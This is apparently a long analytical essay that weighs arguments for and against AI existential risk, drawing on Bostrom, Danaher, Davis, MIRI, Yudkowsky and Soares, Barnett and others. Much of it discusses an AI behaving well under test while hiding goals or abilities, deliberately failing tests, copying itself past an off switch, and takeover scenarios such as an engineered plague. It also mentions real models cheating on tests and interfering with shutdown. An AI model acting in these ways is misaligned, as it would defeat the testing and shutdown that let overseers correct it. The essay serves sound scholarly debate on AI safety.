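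The two replies disagree about how fairly Davis described the book. The forum post found no significant misrepresentation overall. Bensinger thought Davis had exaggerated Bostrom's claims, for example by attributing to him the views that intelligence could be infinite, that it would bring "virtual omnipotence", and that building an intelligent machine would be more or less easy. An AI could have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees without being omnipotent. An objection that works only against the exaggerated claim does not refute the original premise.

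### Testing and the treacherous turn

Bostrom uses a story to answer the proposal that we test an AI before releasing it. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints the story from chapter 8. AI systems gradually take over cars, trains and military vehicles. There are accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic, but engineers respond with smarter systems that have fewer. People who predicted disaster have been wrong for years, and whole industries now depend on further progress. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm. It behaves very well, and even better as it becomes more intelligent, so they release it, and it destroys humanity.

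The treacherous turn argument is that an AI with harmful goals has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it, so we would expect good test results both from a safe system and from a dangerous one that understands its situation. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2012. If a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi cooperates because that currently gets it more digits, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once destroying humanity would get it more.

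The book describes other versions, some of which do not involve waiting to strike. An AI might expect its programmers to replace it with a system that has similar goals. It could then deliberately malfunction in an interesting and reassuring way, so that the programmers think they have learned something and trust the next system more. Or an AI might have the goal of making its sponsor happy and for years find no better method than being helpful, until it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The earlier tests correctly found no harmful plan, but they did not show what the AI would do with abilities it did not yet have.

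An AI might also hide its abilities. Bostrom suggests that it could deliberately fail some of the harder tests, and that a sufficiently intelligent system might adjust its thinking to look innocent if programmers inspected its internal workings. He allows that programmers might briefly be able to catch the system just after it first thinks of deceiving people.

### Does good behaviour count for nothing?

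Danaher objects that this seems to make good behaviour worthless as evidence. He compares Bostrom's reply with sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion.

In his version of the problem of evil, the philosopher William Rowe imagines a deer suffering in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. He argues that the suffering doesn't seem to serve any greater good, so it probably doesn't. He concludes that it is evidence against the existence of a perfectly good and all-powerful God, who would not allow pointless suffering. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems pointless" to "is probably pointless" because they think humans know too little about good and evil to judge what reasons God might have.

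Bostrom rejects a similar inference, from "seems benevolent" to "is probably benevolent". In both cases, the defender appeals to the limits of human understanding and the other party's much greater intelligence.

Critics of sceptical theism say that it leads to moral paralysis. If you found a child tied to a tree and bleeding, you wouldn't know whether to help, because you would have no idea whether the suffering served some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn may lead to a similar paralysis, though only in our dealings with AI. If an AI could hide both its goals and its intelligence, an existing one might already be doing so. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and Watson, the IBM system that won a television quiz.

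Danaher describes two ways to respond. One is to say that suspicion of quiz machines is absurd, so Bostrom should abandon or revise the idea that leads to it. Danaher compares the idea to Hume's argument that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which may be correct but which everyone rightly ignores in daily life. The other is to accept the suspicion, in which case people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and should stop AI research altogether. Danaher does not choose between them, but he gives one reason why doubt may be more reasonable about AI than about God. If God created everything, then everything we observe is evidence of God's intentions, whereas researchers see a confined AI only in artificial conditions.

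The best reply to Danaher is that good behaviour is evidence of safety, but only up to a limit. Suppose that before any tests there is a 60 per cent chance that a system is safe, a 30 per cent chance that it is dangerous in a way the tests would reveal, and a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous but would pass every test. If it passes them all, the probability that it is safe rises to 60 out of 70, or about 86 per cent. The tests were worth doing, but a thousand more of the same kind would not raise the figure further, because a safe system and a successful deceiver would both pass them.

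The reassurance that tests can give depends on how likely the system was to be deceptive before anyone tested it. Watson was extremely unlikely to be deceptive, since nothing about a machine built to answer quiz questions suggested that it could make long-term plans or had any reason to. So we can take the treacherous turn seriously without worrying that Watson was deceiving us.

The comparison with Hume also fails, because his argument applies to all predictions from experience and gives no special reason to doubt that the sun will rise. Bostrom gives a specific reason to doubt one kind of test. A restaurant owner who knows when the inspector is coming has a reason to clean the kitchen that morning, so a clean kitchen tells the inspector little. The inspector can arrive unannounced instead, and researchers can look for tests that an AI does not recognise as tests. They can also examine its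 internal workings and study systems still too weak to deceive anyone.

Part of Danaher's criticism still holds. Bostrom does not estimate in this passage how likely a deceptive AI is, and without that estimate he cannot say how much good behaviour should reassure us. If a defender answers every proposed test by imagining a more cunning AI, the hypothesis becomes harder to refute but also less likely, because it now requires an AI that acquired all these abilities before anyone noticed any of them.

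Present systems only partly fit Bostrom's story. Google's training accident shows that a reassuring result can mislead, but not that the model was planning anything. In the story, the AI behaves better and better until it strikes, whereas real systems have cheated on tests and interfered with shutdown programs while still weak enough for researchers to catch them. These incidents give people warnings that Bostrom's characters never had. The warnings will help less if developers respond with training that only teaches systems to hide the behaviour.

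### Switching it off

Davis thinks this problem is easy because people build the machines. When sent a signal, a device inside a robot and out of its reach could cut the power or set off a small grenade. He would also keep power grids and nuclear weapons under the control of ordinary, well-understood programs.

The forum post lists ways an AI could get around the off switch. It could behave well until society depended on it so heavily that switching it off was unthinkable. It could build another AI with the same goals and no off switch. Or it could wait until it could kill everyone before anyone reached the switch.

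Bostrom argued in 2012 that an AI might try to survive because survival helps with most goals. But he added that software able to copy itself need not preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal. A grenade inside one machine would destroy only one copy.

Davis's position is closer to Bostrom's than this exchange suggests. He accepts that someone foolish or malicious might build a superintelligence that controls its own off switch, and he has no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. At the end of the review, he complains that Bostrom treats a nearly omnipotent AI as inevitable and looks for ways to make it moral, even though people could decide not to build it.

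At present, Davis is right about the switch. Although OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown program in an experiment, its operators could still have cut the power. Bostrom's reply will matter more if AI systems learn to copy themselves onto computers that their operators don't control. Whether they will is close to the question that best divided the sceptical and worried forecasters. Dependence could become a problem sooner, even if the AI isn't cunning, because a hospital that relies on an AI system for every prescription can't switch it off just because staff suspect something is wrong.

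### Giving it good goals

Bostrom answers this objection by arguing that an AI could achieve a good-sounding goal in a terrible way, which he calls perverse instantiation. In the example summarised in *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, people ask an AI to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles instead of making them happy.

Modest goals are not necessarily safe either. Suppose an AI's goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to recheck its count endlessly. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but Bostrom argues that the AI would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and checking used up nothing that mattered to its goal. If the goal also treats energy use as a small loss, the AI will stop once another check is no longer worth the energy. Designers would still have to make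 sure that the goal included every loss that matters.

Davis disagrees with Bostrom mainly about how hard it is to make an AI ethical. He thinks that teaching an AI ethics as people now understand it is one of the easier problems in AI. He suggests choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions, and telling it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He thinks this would at least stop an AI from enslaving or exterminating us, though he doesn't present it as a complete theory of ethics.

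The forum post calls this a reasonable idea but finds two problems. An AI that followed the rule would probably not take over the world, but it might not stop a rival's AI from doing so. And nobody knows what the chosen people would have thought about questions that never arose in their lifetimes, such as whether to release tiny robots that give morphine to suffering wild animals. The post adds that the people need not be dead, since the AI could consult the opinions that living people held in 2015.

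MIRI replies that programmers who try to define "Gandhi" and "preferences" before they have an advanced AI have to rely on their own imperfect definitions. If they wait and ask the AI what Gandhi would have wanted, they need a reason to trust its answer. Bensinger adds that Bostrom favoured tying an AI's values to "an object at a particular time", so this part of Davis's proposal was already in the book.

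One part of Bostrom's case is outdated. He wrote that a definition of a moral term would ultimately have to be expressed in a programming language and in the contents of a computer's memory. Developers now train language models on human writing and can give them Davis's instruction in plain English. Whether early writers expected AI to misunderstand such instructions is a separate dispute. But AI systems can still disobey a clear instruction, as most of Vaid's agents did after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted.

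### Would a very intelligent system know better?

The other way to get good goals is to hope that intelligence brings them. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a blog post on Bostrom's paper, Danaher sets out the objection as an argument. Shortened, it runs:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs will be, including its moral beliefs.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs will be motivated to act on them.
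3. Accurate moral beliefs forbid some goals.
4. Therefore, the more intelligent an agent is, the less free it is to have just any goal.

Bostrom had considered this objection. He notes that the second premise is false if Hume was right that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. But many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom offers three replies that do not depend on it. An AI might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the kind of moral beliefs that would motivate it. Or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing like beliefs or desires.

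Bostrom also considers the philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary hedonist, who cares about all his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be intelligent, because "intelligence" here means skill at prediction and planning.

Danaher finds these replies too quick. If moral beliefs motivate at all, he expects them to motivate very strongly, so it isn't obvious that other desires could override them. The suggestion about alien minds assumes that someone could build such a system to pursue any goal, which is what the orthogonality thesis was supposed to establish. He calls the answer to Parfit a "dubious definitional game", because people who are very good at planning may be exactly those who could not remain indifferent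 to their future Tuesdays.

The criticism of the alien-mind reply is correct. Danaher has a point about Parfit's hedonist, but it does not extend to the AI systems people worry about. The hedonist cares about pain on a Tuesday only once Tuesday arrives, so he books Tuesday operations that he will later be desperate to cancel. A good planner would foresee this conflict and might want to remove it. A system that always wants as many paperclips as possible has no such conflict.

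In a later post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher became more sympathetic to Bostrom's reply that an agent needs many true beliefs to get what it wants, but perhaps not true moral beliefs. He compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution favours beliefs that help creatures survive, whether or not they are true. The reply is Bostrom's strongest. To manipulate people, an AI would need to know what they consider right and wrong, as Davis points out, but not whether they are correct, just as an atheist can learn what Catholics believe without becoming a Catholic.

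Danaher concludes that the objection might be sound, but that we should act as if the orthogonality thesis were true because so much is at stake. That is sensible advice, but it gives no further reason to believe the thesis.

Leonard Dung later defended the thesis in a different way. His summary of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* begins with some weak evidence against the thesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few of the great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. This might suggest that intellectual ability brings moral insight, but many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and didn't need exceptional intelligence to oppose Hitler.

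Dung grants that a superintelligence could know what is morally right and could reconsider its goals. Like Häggström, he argues that it would usually have no reason to change them, because it would judge any change by its current goals. If you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to start supporting the other side, since you might then start playing for them. You would still have this reason if you knew that the other team deserved to win.

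Dung's answer is better than Bostrom's because it doesn't require the AI to be ignorant of morality or strangely built. But it is about an agent that already has a final goal in which morality plays no part. Developers shape a system's goals during training, while it is also learning about morality, and this might produce a system that cares about acting well. By Dung's argument, that system would keep its goals too. He gives only tentative reasons to think that reinforcement learning would produce systems to which the thesis applies, and he leaves open how hard it would be to give them good goals.

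### Is intelligence a single quantity?

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the rate at which an AI's intelligence increases equals the effort going into improving it ("optimisation power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). If a more intelligent AI can put more effort into improving itself, and recalcitrance does not rise too fast, progress accelerates.

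Davis objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as one number, and that without this assumption Bostrom has much less reason to expect rapid progress. Nobody knows how to measure intelligence across animals, or which mental processes made Einstein exceptional.

Bostrom had anticipated half of this. As MIRI's reply shows, he described the equations as "intended for illustration only" and said that one could represent an AI's abilities in many dimensions. He also wrote that if we somehow learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, because it might have a collection of tricks for solving IQ tests and be good at little else.

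But calling a model simplified does not show that its conclusion holds without the simplification. The forum post's author, who is otherwise critical of Davis, accepts that chapter 4 would have been stronger if Bostrom had considered several dimensions. The author still expects rapid progress unless the abilities that matter for self-improvement run into a bottleneck.

Bensinger tries to repair the argument with a version from Chalmers that does not mention intelligence. If people can build systems that are better than they are at programming, those systems may be able to build still better programmers, and programming ability may correlate with other reasoning abilities. This version makes it clearer what evidence would help, namely whether progress in programming speeds up further progress in programming, and whether other important abilities improve with it or lag far behind.

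Davis and Bensinger also disagree about how much speed matters. Davis says that running a machine faster only saves time, since a slower one could eventually do the same work. Bensinger replies that saving time can be decisive. AI scientists that thought a million times faster than people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. He adds in a footnote that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, building it might take most of the time, however fast the AI thinks.

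Present AI systems make Davis's objection stronger than the replies allow. These systems have solved open problems in mathematics, but METR considered even their best designs for new tests only borderline acceptable. Such uneven performance makes a sudden jump in every ability at once less likely, which weakens the First Mover premise most. It does not weaken Carlsmith's argument in the same way, because he requires only that a system outperform the best humans at some tasks that give power.

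### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in this 2025 book. It comes to a much stronger conclusion than Bostrom's, who wrote only that extinction "could easily" happen. The thesis, which the University of Texas site Ethics Unwrapped quotes in its discussion of the book, covers any group that builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The main argument has roughly five lines:

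1. Training: developers train AI systems without being able to choose or understand in detail what the systems will want.
2. Strange goals: a superintelligence trained in this way would have goals that leave no place for people.
3. Superiority: it would be able to defeat humanity.
4. No second try: by the time an AI clearly revealed how dangerous it was, it would be too late to stop it.
5. Therefore, if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like the present ones, everyone will die.

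The conclusion is conditional, so the argument doesn't depend on a forecast of when anyone will build a superintelligence. Both of the first two lines are necessary, because a system might have tolerable goals even if nobody chose them in detail.

The fourth line answers the proposal to test first. Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains this answer by comparing AI with spaceflight. Engineers who crash a spacecraft lose a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars but can try again, while people who fail to control a superintelligence may not get another attempt. Adler also compares the way companies give AI systems goals to alchemy, because the companies lack the precise engineering that lets rocket scientists aim at unfamiliar destinations. This is the book's answer to the suggestion that developers simply give AI good goals.

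The off-switch objection is that people could pull the plug on an AI that had to trick or bribe them. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could copy itself widely, or email a laboratory instructions and payment to make a plague that only the AI could cure. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts their main story, in which a virus that seems mild causes hundreds of rare cancers, so people turn to the AI for treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they are not predicting this scenario. Such a story can show that a takeover is conceivable, but supporting the third line, that the AI would win, also requires a reason to think its other routes would work if people blocked this one.

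MIRI also published online resources with a page for each chapter that answers common questions. These include a longer defence of orthogonality, so the authors did consider the objection that a very intelligent system would know better. Another objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity. The book describes intelligence as the ability to predict the world and steer it towards chosen outcomes, which doesn't require a single scale. But the argument still depends on AI becoming good enough at every kind of prediction and steering that a takeover would involve.

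Reviewers were less satisfied with the evidence for strange goals. Like Erhardt's version, the book relies on comparing training to natural selection. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* suggests that the comparison may confuse more than it explains. Carlsmith, one of the critics listed in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them want it. Language models, by contrast, learn human concepts from human writing, and training might turn some of these into goals.

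The philosopher Will MacAskill called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disappointing in a review quoted by the website CPAML. He thought the book relied too much on the comparison with evolution and on an unstated assumption that AI progress will make a sudden jump. He also accused it of conflating misalignment with catastrophic misalignment, the same gap between the first and second lines of the argument that Thorstad's green tea example exposed. Adam Becker complained in The Atlantic that the authors do not make "an evidence-based scientific case", according to Wikipedia's article on the book.

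Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu raise a related objection in the title of their critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. It resembles Danaher's complaint about Bostrom. If we can learn almost nothing about a superintelligence from the good behaviour of weaker systems, it is hard to say what could count against the book's thesis before anyone builds one. The fourth line does have this problem, but the first two can be tested now. Developers could publish the values they intend to give a model, and outsiders could check whether it acts on them in situations unlike its training. If models kept passing this test as they became more capable, the case for strange goals would weaken. Yudkowsky and Soares could still reply that the last step, to a system strong enough to win, differs from all the earlier ones, but they would then need to explain how.

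## Did early writers expect AI to misunderstand human values?

Language models can usually work out what people mean by an ordinary request, and they give sensible answers to many moral questions. Some critics infer that the case for AI existential risk started from a false premise, because Yudkowsky and others had warned about machines that follow instructions so literally that the results are disastrous. Defenders reply that the premise concerned only whether an AI would care about human values, not whether it would understand them. Both sides can quote early texts, because those texts make more than one claim. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) distinguishes three claims, which can be labelled as follows.

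- Understanding: an AI will not understand what people value.
- Specifying: it is hard to write down human values, or extract them from data, in a form that people can use as an AI's goal.
- Pursuing: it is hard to make an AI pursue those values.

Suppose parents leave a note for a babysitter. The evening can go wrong because the babysitter doesn't understand what the parents want, because the note leaves out a nut allergy, or because the babysitter reads a perfect note and ignores it. Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others.

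### What the early texts claimed

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. Your mother is trapped in a burning building and you can't reach her. The device doesn't accept English, so you identify her with a photograph and tell it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. You also care about her health and state of mind, and a little about the family dog, so the list of corrections never ends.

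The Outcome Pump story illustrates Specifying. The Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anyone. Yudkowsky adds that a safe genie would have to share your values, but he doesn't discuss how hard it would be to build one. In a note added in May 2024, he denied ever arguing that a superintelligence would struggle to understand human values. He said the essay was about how complicated those values are, and therefore how much people would have to get an AI to want. The 2007 essay is consistent with his denial, although it doesn't set out the larger argument about AI.

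Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, But Doesn't Care* explicitly rejects Understanding. It answers people who thought that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also know what we meant. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know. But he expected programmers to start with a "seed AI", a simpler system that improves itself, and to choose its goals before it understood much. They could not just tell the seed to become friendly later, because they would have to express "friendly" in code, with "no ghost in the machine" to work out what they meant. By the time the system understood them, it would already have a different goal and no reason to give it up. Bensinger therefore claims both Specifying and Pursuing.

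Barnett points out that Bensinger's title is easy to misread. The genie cares intensely about the objective its programmers wrote, but not about what they meant by it.

Bostrom describes a similar problem in *Superintelligence*. Programmers who want an AI to promote happiness need to define happiness in ordinary language, which philosophers have not agreed how to do, and then translate the definition into code. An AI with the goal "make us happy" might put electrodes in our brains, or copy our minds onto computers and replay one blissful minute forever. When an imagined reader objects that a superintelligence would know better, Bostrom answers, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but says its goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

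In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, Yudkowsky wrote that people get what they programmed, which may not be what they wanted. He added that an AI needs more than an accurate model of reality to reason morally as we would like.

### Soares on learning values

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the most detailed account of the three claims. He writes that designers have to build a system to act on their intentions, because it could work out what they intended and still not do it. Similarly, people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway.

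In a section of the paper titled "Valuable Goals Cannot Be Directly Specified", Soares discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a simple system to recognise happy faces, voices and body language, and then have an intelligent system produce as much of this happiness as possible. Soares expects that the intelligent system would make huge numbers of easily made mechanical dolls. To take an invented example, suppose seven tonnes of material is enough for either 100 adults weighing 70 kilograms each or 700,000 dolls weighing 10 grams each. If the goal counts only smiles, the dolls score 7,000 times as high as the adults. Forbidding dolls would not solve the problem, because the system would look for the next easiest way to increase the count.

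Nobody can write a good rule by hand for recognising cats either, but a computer can learn to recognise them from examples. Soares suggests that an AI might learn values the same way, though he sees several difficulties.

- The examples may leave out something too obvious to mention. If nobody includes smiling dolls and labels them worthless, the system may learn that anything that looks happy is valuable.
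- The system could ask people about unclear cases, but it might spend weeks asking about wind and altitude before it asked whether happy people need brains.
- A lesson may stop working when the system's picture of the world changes. Suppose it learns to value diamond by counting carbon atoms, and then adopts a theory of physics that contains only protons, neutrons and electrons. It may no longer find anything that it recognises as carbon.

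Soares also considers a system that builds a model of its operator, identifies the operator's preferences within that model, and adopts them as its own goals. In the 2016 version of the paper, he writes that safely extracting preferences in this way "would be no easy task". Barnett correctly quotes this as evidence for Specifying, but Soares means finding the preferences inside the machine's own model and connecting them to its goals, which is much harder than asking the machine moral questions.

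Soares later defended himself by quoting this paper's abstract, which warns that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions might still not act on them. That sentence comes from the 2016 revision. The original abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2015), warns that a formal specification of human intentions might match them poorly. His defence still holds, because the 2015 introduction already distinguishes understanding intentions from acting on them. But someone who read only the first abstract could reasonably think that specification was the main problem.

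In a 2017 talk, Soares used the *Fantasia* scene in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional portrayal of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cares about. Soares then said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good way for a system to learn values and in connecting the result properly to the part that chooses actions, so he was worried about both Specifying and Pursuing.

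Other MIRI work from this period also treats Specifying as important. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein) has a section on "Value Specification". *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) lists specifying the right kind of objective as one of two major technical obstacles to alignment.

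### Barnett's argument

Barnett does not accuse MIRI of believing in Understanding, and says so repeatedly. In brief, his argument is:

1. MIRI's writers said it would be hard to produce a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, in a form that people can inspect and use.
2. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, at least for outcomes described in text.
3. So this part of alignment is easier than they suggested, and they should probably be more optimistic about alignment as a whole.

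A function here is anything that takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is. Barnett thinks such a function is more useful than an AI that only understands human values, because that AI might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly. He accepts that this does not show GPT-4 cares about human values.

He also defends using ordinary human judgement as the standard. The 2007 essay refers to the judgements that "you would make" about your mother's rescue, and any decent adult could make them. Yudkowsky has also said that he would settle for an AI that almost certainly does not kill everyone, and that he does not use "alignment" to mean perfect agreement with human values.

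Barnett later explained how a reliable function would help with Pursuing. If human values are extremely complicated, developers may have to put a lot of detail into an AI's goals. With a reliable function, the goal could be as short as "bring about outcomes that the function rates highly."

### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgements easily. The hard part, he said, was getting the right values into its preferences. In his comparison, better ball bearings may be useful in a perpetual motion machine, but they shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about building one. This explains why he was unmoved, but perpetual motion is impossible, so the comparison won't persuade someone who thinks Pursuing is merely difficult.

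Bensinger asked what GPT-4 adds, since an AI could already consult a person. Barnett answered that having the function in a computer is much more useful. He is right, because developers can ask a model to judge millions of outcomes during training, which no person could do. But a model with ordinary human judgement will not help with cases that ordinary people would get wrong.

Soares thought Barnett had set the standard too low, because answering moral questions as well as a person does is different from identifying something that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model judges plans well, except that one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that it rates as the best plan imaginable. Someone who asks the model about ten plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of encountering such an error, but a system that searches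 a million plans for the highest rating will find about 100 of these disastrous plans and probably choose one.

Yudkowsky added that developers cannot connect a function directly to an AI's goals, because the function has to exist physically. If a person approves outcomes by pressing a button, a powerful AI might drug the person or seize the button. Barnett is more optimistic about keeping control of whoever or whatever judges the outcomes. He expects checking an AI's work to be easier than doing it, and thinks people can use less autonomous AI tools to help.

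These replies weaken Barnett's conclusion more than his historical claim. MIRI's writers claimed Specifying, and many of their examples required only common sense. GPT-4's answers would rule out blowing up the building or flooding the room. But Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that a sufficiently intelligent genie would find methods that no human would think of, and Soares made the same point about powerful search in 2015. The modest version of Specifying, that it is hard to get a usable statement of ordinary human judgement, has therefore become much less plausible. The more demanding version, that it is hard to get a statement that stays reliable when a very capable system searches for whatever the statement rates highest, remains largely untested.

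Barnett also cites a passage from Arbital, an online reference work on alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, as evidence that MIRI considered Specifying unsolved. The passage describes an ideal function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns the universe's true value. According to the passage, nobody had proposed a workable way to obtain such a function as of 2017. GPT-4 does something easier, because the writer of an English description has already selected the facts that matter. If the writer reports that everyone is smiling but omits the electrodes causing the smiles, even a good judge of reports will give the wrong answer.

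### When was the AI supposed to understand?

Bensinger did concede that he and Yudkowsky were wrong about timing, because they had not expected AI to become so good with language before it could match humans in general science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", but GPT-4 could understand English sentences and was still far from being able to control Earth's destiny.

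This is the closest these writers came to endorsing Understanding. They expected machines to understand people eventually, but perhaps too late for anyone to use that understanding when choosing a powerful system's goals. Their prediction about timing was wrong, and it made Specifying look harder than it turned out to be.

A later dispute about Bostrom depends on the same point. One critic wrote that Bostrom was wrong because AI will probably understand what we mean before it becomes superintelligent, and cited the passage about making us happy. Other readers were baffled, since Bostrom says there that the AI may understand. The critic explained that he meant an earlier moment, when programmers give the AI its goal. If the programmers already had a weaker AI with a good concept of happiness, they would presumably use that concept instead of writing a poor definition in code. So Bostrom must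 have expected that they wouldn't have such an AI in time.

The inference is reasonable, but the passage does not require it. Even if a weaker AI had a good concept of happiness, its developers might be unable to locate that concept or turn it into a goal. Bostrom also discussed indirect methods, in which an AI works out what people would want on reflection, so he did not think programmers had to write every value by hand. On the fairest reading, he rejected Understanding as a claim about superintelligence, endorsed Specifying as a claim about goals written in code, and said little in these passages about what weaker systems would understand.

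| Text | Understanding | Specifying | Pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2007 | Does not arise, because the device has no mind | The central claim | Implied, because a safe genie must share your values |
| Bensinger, 2013 | Rejected for a superintelligence | Claimed for the goals of a seed AI | Claimed |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Rejected for a superintelligence | Claimed for goals written in code | Claimed, because an AI may know what we meant and keep its original goal |
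| Soares, 2015 to 2017 | Rejected | Claimed for hand-written goals and, in part, for learned ones | Claimed |

Critics are therefore wrong to say that these authors expected a superintelligence to misunderstand us, and defenders are wrong to say that the argument was only ever about whether it would care. Soares defends his own position better. He says that he long considered Pursuing the larger problem, and often began with the complexity of values because audiences found it easier to grasp. That may be true, but readers who took Specifying to be an important part of the case read the texts correctly.

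### The argument without Specifying

Dropping Specifying but keeping Pursuing changes the meaning of "doesn't care." In the early texts, an AI follows the objective its programmers wrote and causes disaster because that objective is wrong. The worry now is that training will not give an AI the objective its developers chose, even if they chose well. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* calls this concern central to the case for strange goals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who defends the old worry and then relies on the new one has changed the argument.

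The old examples of brooms and burning buildings show what happens when a machine perfectly obeys a bad instruction, so they give little reason to expect a machine to disobey a good one. Evidence for that expectation has to come from how training works and how trained systems behave, as in Vaid's experiments on cheating. Conversations in which a model gives good moral answers, like the one Thorstad reported, are better evidence against the modest version of Specifying than against Pursuing.

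The complexity of human values also becomes less important as a reason for pessimism. Complicated values are hard to describe, but that matters less if developers can refer to a model's judgement. An AI is also unlikely to acquire complicated values by chance, but the same is true of fairly simple values. If a goal requires 20 yes-or-no details to be right and training sets each at random, all 20 will be right about once in a million tries. A goal with 1,000 such details is far less likely to come out right, but random training would almost always fail with 20 too. The argument therefore depends much more on whether training resembles chance than on how complicated human values are.

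The harder someone thinks Pursuing is, the less this should raise their optimism. Suppose developers need both a good specification and an AI that adopts it. If, to use invented numbers, they have a 30 per cent chance of the first and, given that, a 40 per cent chance of the second, their chance of success is 12 per cent. Raising the chance of a good specification to 90 per cent raises their chance of success to 36 per cent. But if the chance that the AI adopts the specification is only 5 per cent, the same improvement raises their chance of success from 1.5 to 4.5 per cent. Barnett and Soares could therefore agree about what GPT-4 can do and still disagree about how much that should reassure us.

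In Carlsmith's argument, the change mainly weakens the case for Alignment Difficulty, because developers have an easy way to judge many outcomes and correct a system's behaviour. The premise could still be true, since a system might learn to satisfy the judge without adopting the values behind its judgements. Developers could test this by training a strong model to get high ratings from a weaker one, then asking people to examine its highest-rated plans. If those plans remained good as the strong model improved, even the demanding version of Specifying would look doubtful. If the ratings kept rising while the plans got worse, developers would have a function that works for ordinary questions but is unsafe to use as a goal.

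## Do arguments against AI existential risk pass the same tests?

Critics of the case for AI existential risk have made most of their arguments in newspapers, interviews and blog posts, and they seldom number their premises either. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate three of the most popular arguments as premises and conclusions. They don't claim that any particular critic accepts every premise, and by "existential risk" they mean only the risk of extinction. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and that is a reason to check that the reconstructions are fair.

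The table also includes a fourth argument, that claims about AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, meaning that nothing could count as evidence against them.

| Argument | What it would show if sound | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Talk of extinction draws attention from present harms | How likely extinction is |
| Human Frailty | Measures against human error and misuse are enough to manage the risk | Whether people will take those measures |
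| Checkpoints for Intervention | People can prevent a catastrophe | Whether they will |
| Unfalsifiability | Nobody has scientific support for the claim that AI will destroy humanity | Whether the claim is true |

None of these conclusions is that the risk is low. Objections to individual premises of the risk case, such as doubts about instrumental convergence, bear more directly on whether it is.

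### The Distraction Argument

In plain words, the argument runs:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms that AI causes today.
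3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature argued along these lines, as did the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. They point to harms such as misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy.

The argument is valid and depends mostly on its first premise, which makes four causal claims. Swoboda and colleagues doubt all four. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings about extinction do. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

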